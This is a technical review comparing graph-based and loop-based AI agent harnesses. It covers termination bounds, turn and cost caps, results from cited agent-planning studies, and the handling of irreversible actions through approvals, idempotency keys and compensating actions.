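The termination argument covers one plan version. Each step v has a timeout τᵥ and a retry budget bᵥ, so it can run at most bᵥ + 1 times. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, there is always an unfinished step that isn't waiting for another unfinished step. That step can run, fail or be skipped, and a finished step never restarts. The plan therefore ends within

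Σ τᵥ(bᵥ + 1) + Σ T_human

where the second sum covers steps that wait for a person's approval, each for at most T_human.

The argument assumes that the harness can stop a step at its timeout and that it counts every retry. The specification's table of permitted state changes also has no entry for a local repair, so it is unclear how many extra runs a repair allows. An approved step returns to the "ready" state, and nothing in the table prevents it from requesting approval again. An implementation would have to count repairs and record approvals.

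Wei's largest gap is the lack of a maximum number of plan versions. The fixed order of recovery delays each new plan but doesn't limit how many there can be. A simple fix is to allow at most R versions. If every version has the same time limit, the total limit is R times that.

A loop that is guaranteed to end may also fail to produce a correct result. Checks can be wrong, and their reliabilities multiply, as in the earlier formulas for steps in sequence. If each of eight checks is right 95% of the time when it accepts an output, Wei's formula guarantees only a 66% chance that all eight outputs are correct.

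Graph Harness is a position paper. Wei has published a plan to compare seven designs on 50 tasks, but no working system or experiments. Wei estimates that a minimal version would need 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop, and suspects that the overhead would outweigh the benefits on tasks of one to three steps.

### A worked bound

Suppose that a plan has 8 steps, that each step gets 3 attempts, and that the system may use 3 plan versions. The number of step runs is at most

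8 × 3 × 3 = 72

If each run is an agent loop with a cap of 20 turns, the whole job can take at most 72 × 20 = 1,440 model turns. The table shows how close different failures come to this limit when each step depends on the one before:

| What happens | Step runs | Model turns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every step works the first time | 8 | 160 |
| The first step can never succeed | 9 | 180 |
| Only the last step fails, and new plans reuse finished results | 16 | 320 |
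| Only the last step fails, and new plans start over | 30 | 600 |
| Worst case | 72 | 1,440 |

The loop must end, because nothing the model does can produce a 1,441st turn. It may still be slow and expensive. At 10 seconds per turn, the worst case takes four hours. Guerin and Guerin estimate that a loop with 18 tool calls uses 250,000 tokens, so 72 such loops would use about 18 million. At the GPT-5.6 prices used earlier, that would cost $18 with the cheapest model and about $90 with the most expensive, excluding output.

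The limit is so high because nested caps multiply. Each cap looks modest, but raising all three factors in the first formula by one doubles the step runs to 9 × 4 × 4 = 144. A single budget shared by the whole job, say 300 turns, avoids this and can be used alongside the smaller caps.

### Task-Decoupled Planning and the 82% saving

Wei cites measured results from two related systems to support separating planning from execution. These results don't come from tests of Graph Harness, and the headline figures need some context.

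*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), a nested design. A supervisor model divides the task into a DAG of subtasks. For each subtask, a planner and an executor work in a loop, with access only to that subtask's history and the results the subtask depends on. In one example, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it looks for other transport within the flight subtask, and the hotel search continues undisturbed.

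The 82% is a reduction in output tokens on HotpotQA, compared with Plan-and-Act, a method that revises a global plan as it goes. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, the reduction was 70% to 75%. The cost comparison leaves out input tokens, which often make up most of an agent's usage, and it leaves out the ordinary loop. The success figures do include the loop:

| Test | Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | TDP |
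|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| | GPT-4o | 73% | 48% | 69% |
| ScienceWorld, average score | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| TravelPlanner, fully valid plans | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

TDP clearly beat Plan-and-Act on the first two tests but was about level with ReAct. On TravelPlanner, 0.8% is one plan out of 120. For that test, Li and colleagues emphasize an average of several partial scores, on which TDP led.

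TDP relies on a cap on actions to end a run, such as 60 for ScienceWorld. Its DAG doesn't guarantee an end, because the supervisor may add subtasks during the run. Each action requires at least two model calls, one to choose it and one to evaluate the result, so 60 actions require at least 120 calls. In the published pseudocode, the counter rises only when the agent acts. If no subtask were ready to run, the supervisor could keep revising the graph without ever reaching the cap.

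### Routine and the jump from 41% to 96%

*Routine* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a written procedure for answering personnel questions at a company with more than 8,000 employees. With the procedure, GPT-4o's tool-calling accuracy rose from 41.1% to 96.3%, and Qwen3-14B's from 32.6% to 83.3%.

People wrote all seven procedures, each with four to seven steps, and named the tool to use at each step. Without a procedure, the models had to choose among 25 tools, and choosing the wrong one caused over 85% of their errors. Much of the gain therefore comes from telling the model which tool to call. The reference answers may also favor the procedures, because GPT-4o followed the same procedures when it produced those answers.

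The 96.3% accuracy is per tool call, not per job. Zeng and colleagues split 200 jobs into 1,148 calls and supplied the correct earlier history for each, so one mistake couldn't affect the next call. If errors were independent, about 81% of jobs would have no error at that rate.

The study tests whether a model benefits from knowing the procedure, not whether the workflow should be acyclic. After training on 537 example jobs, Qwen3-14B reached 90.2% with no procedure in its prompt.

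### How to choose a cap

A low turn limit cuts off runs that would have finished. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on five bug-fixing tasks, first with a limit of 60 turns. The limit stopped 112 runs, and 108 of them completed successfully when they had 120 turns. This happened even though the limit was well above the median run length on each task, which ranged from 12 to 38 turns. Runs with brief task descriptions were stopped more often because they take more turns.

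*Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculated the loss from a cap set at the 75th percentile of unrestricted runs. On coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered success by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most of the loss came from throwing away unfinished work. If the harness instead submitted the current patch at the cap, success fell by at most 4.3 points for the same saving.

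A high cap mostly pays for failures, since an agent that can't solve a task often continues until something stops it. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most of its agent's failed runs ended at the cost or turn limit. Suppose that 70% of runs succeed after an average of 20 turns and the rest continue to the cap. With a cap of 75, the average run takes

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 75 = 36.5 turns

With a cap of 150, it takes 59 turns, even if none of the extra turns solves anything. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, cost grew faster than the number of turns, roughly as the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run that is twice as long costs about 2.3 times as much.

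Stopping when the work is done saves more than a cap does. In the same Qwen runs, stopping the first time the patch passed cut the cost by 26% to 31% and changed the success rate by no more than three points, although the rate fell by 3.9 points in a later test on new tasks. *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop, and it lowered mini-SWE-agent's cost by 19% without lowering its success rate. It also gives the agent lessons from those runs, so early stopping may not account for the whole saving.

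An agent should also know how much of its budget is left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a running count of commands to each tool result because agents without it tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

Adding a second cap to a loop may give little extra protection. *CodeClash* (2025) limited each editing session to 30 turns and $1. Agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns. A reasonable approach is to measure ordinary runs, set the turn cap well above what nearly all of them use, and set the money cap at what the user can afford to lose. The harness should save the current work when a run reaches either cap.

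### Actions that can't be undone

A turn cap can't prevent a destructive first action, so Wei also sorts steps by their side effects. The harness can freely repeat steps that only read data. It allows fewer retries for steps that write, delete or send messages, and it doesn't start them speculatively alongside other steps.

A step above a chosen level of risk waits for a person's approval. If nobody answers in time, the harness treats the request as refused and cancels the step. The request should show the exact action, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, because the plan may leave out these details.

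Retries can repeat an action that has already taken effect, just as a restart after a crash can. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the harness records a timeout and pays again. The worked example's limits of three attempts and three plan versions would allow nine payments.

The usual protection is to make the action idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Wei suggests attaching a unique ID to each request, though not every service supports such IDs. A payment service that recognizes the ID can return the original result instead of paying again. The ID has to stay the same across plan versions as well as retries, or the service will treat the new plan's payment as a separate one.

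A compensating action offsets something that has already happened, such as refunding a payment or shutting down a rented machine. It can fail, and some actions, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read, have no compensation.

Wei excludes one form of competition between steps because the harness would have to stop the losing steps midway and clean up after them. But the design still lets two alternative patches run at the same time. Once one succeeds, the other is marked as skipped, even if it is still running. If both patches edit the same files, the harness needs to give each its own copy or be able to undo the unfinished edits.

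Keeping irreversible actions out of the loop is often the simplest design. An agent can improve an email over ten revisions without sending it early if it has no tool for sending. After approval, a separate step sends the final version once, and the workflow doesn't return to the loop.

### The case for strict graphs

Advocates of graphs argue that a loop relies too much on the model. Wei points out that a rule such as "run the tests after the edit" exists only in the model's context, where nothing enforces it. A model can also change its plan without leaving a clear record, which makes failures hard to trace. Even a plan with no parallel steps would keep the benefits of limited recovery and a reliable log.

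Wei's survey offers some informal support for restricting how graphs behave. Repeated failure loops appeared in three of four graph-based projects but in none of seven state machines. But Wei calls the classification subjective, and the paper's project list has only four state machines.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single loop forces different kinds of work into one context and one sequence, so it can't easily isolate parallel tasks or recover partial progress after a failure. But the graphs it calls for change as the work proceeds, so its argument supports explicit structure rather than a ban on cycles.

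*SPIN* describes a planner for industrial agents that keeps the strict DAG. It reports that language models often write plans that are invalid or needlessly long. The planner checks each plan and has the model repair it before anything runs. It then evaluates the plan's opening portions so that it can stop before the end.

### The case for simple loops

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, recommends starting with a single agent in a loop and adding structure only when it measurably helps. A simple system costs less and is easier to debug, and a company can deploy it in weeks. The guide estimates that multi-agent systems take months and use 10 to 15 times as many tokens. This estimate compares single-agent with multi-agent systems, so it doesn't show that a small DAG would be expensive.

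In their survey of agent harnesses, Guo and colleagues argue that feedback is what makes a system an agent. They say designs that only prepare the right input for each step have no built-in way to detect that the work has gone off course or to recover from an error. They still want the harness to provide checks, saved states and recovery, so they are not defending an unlimited loop.

The two sides agree about many tasks. Wei recommends a loop or a changeable graph for open-ended research and for outages with an unknown cause. Anthropic advises against fixed sequences when the work requires backtracking, but recommends them for approvals and compliance checks, where an auditor may need to retrace every step.

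They disagree more about ordinary programming. Wei expects most bug fixes to suit a static DAG because a planner can set out the dependencies in advance. Anthropic considers software development a good fit for agents because automated tests provide feedback for repeated attempts. For the failing test, a planner can set out the steps of finding the fault, writing a patch and running the test, but if the patch fails, the next attempt depends on what the failure reveals, which can't be foreseen.
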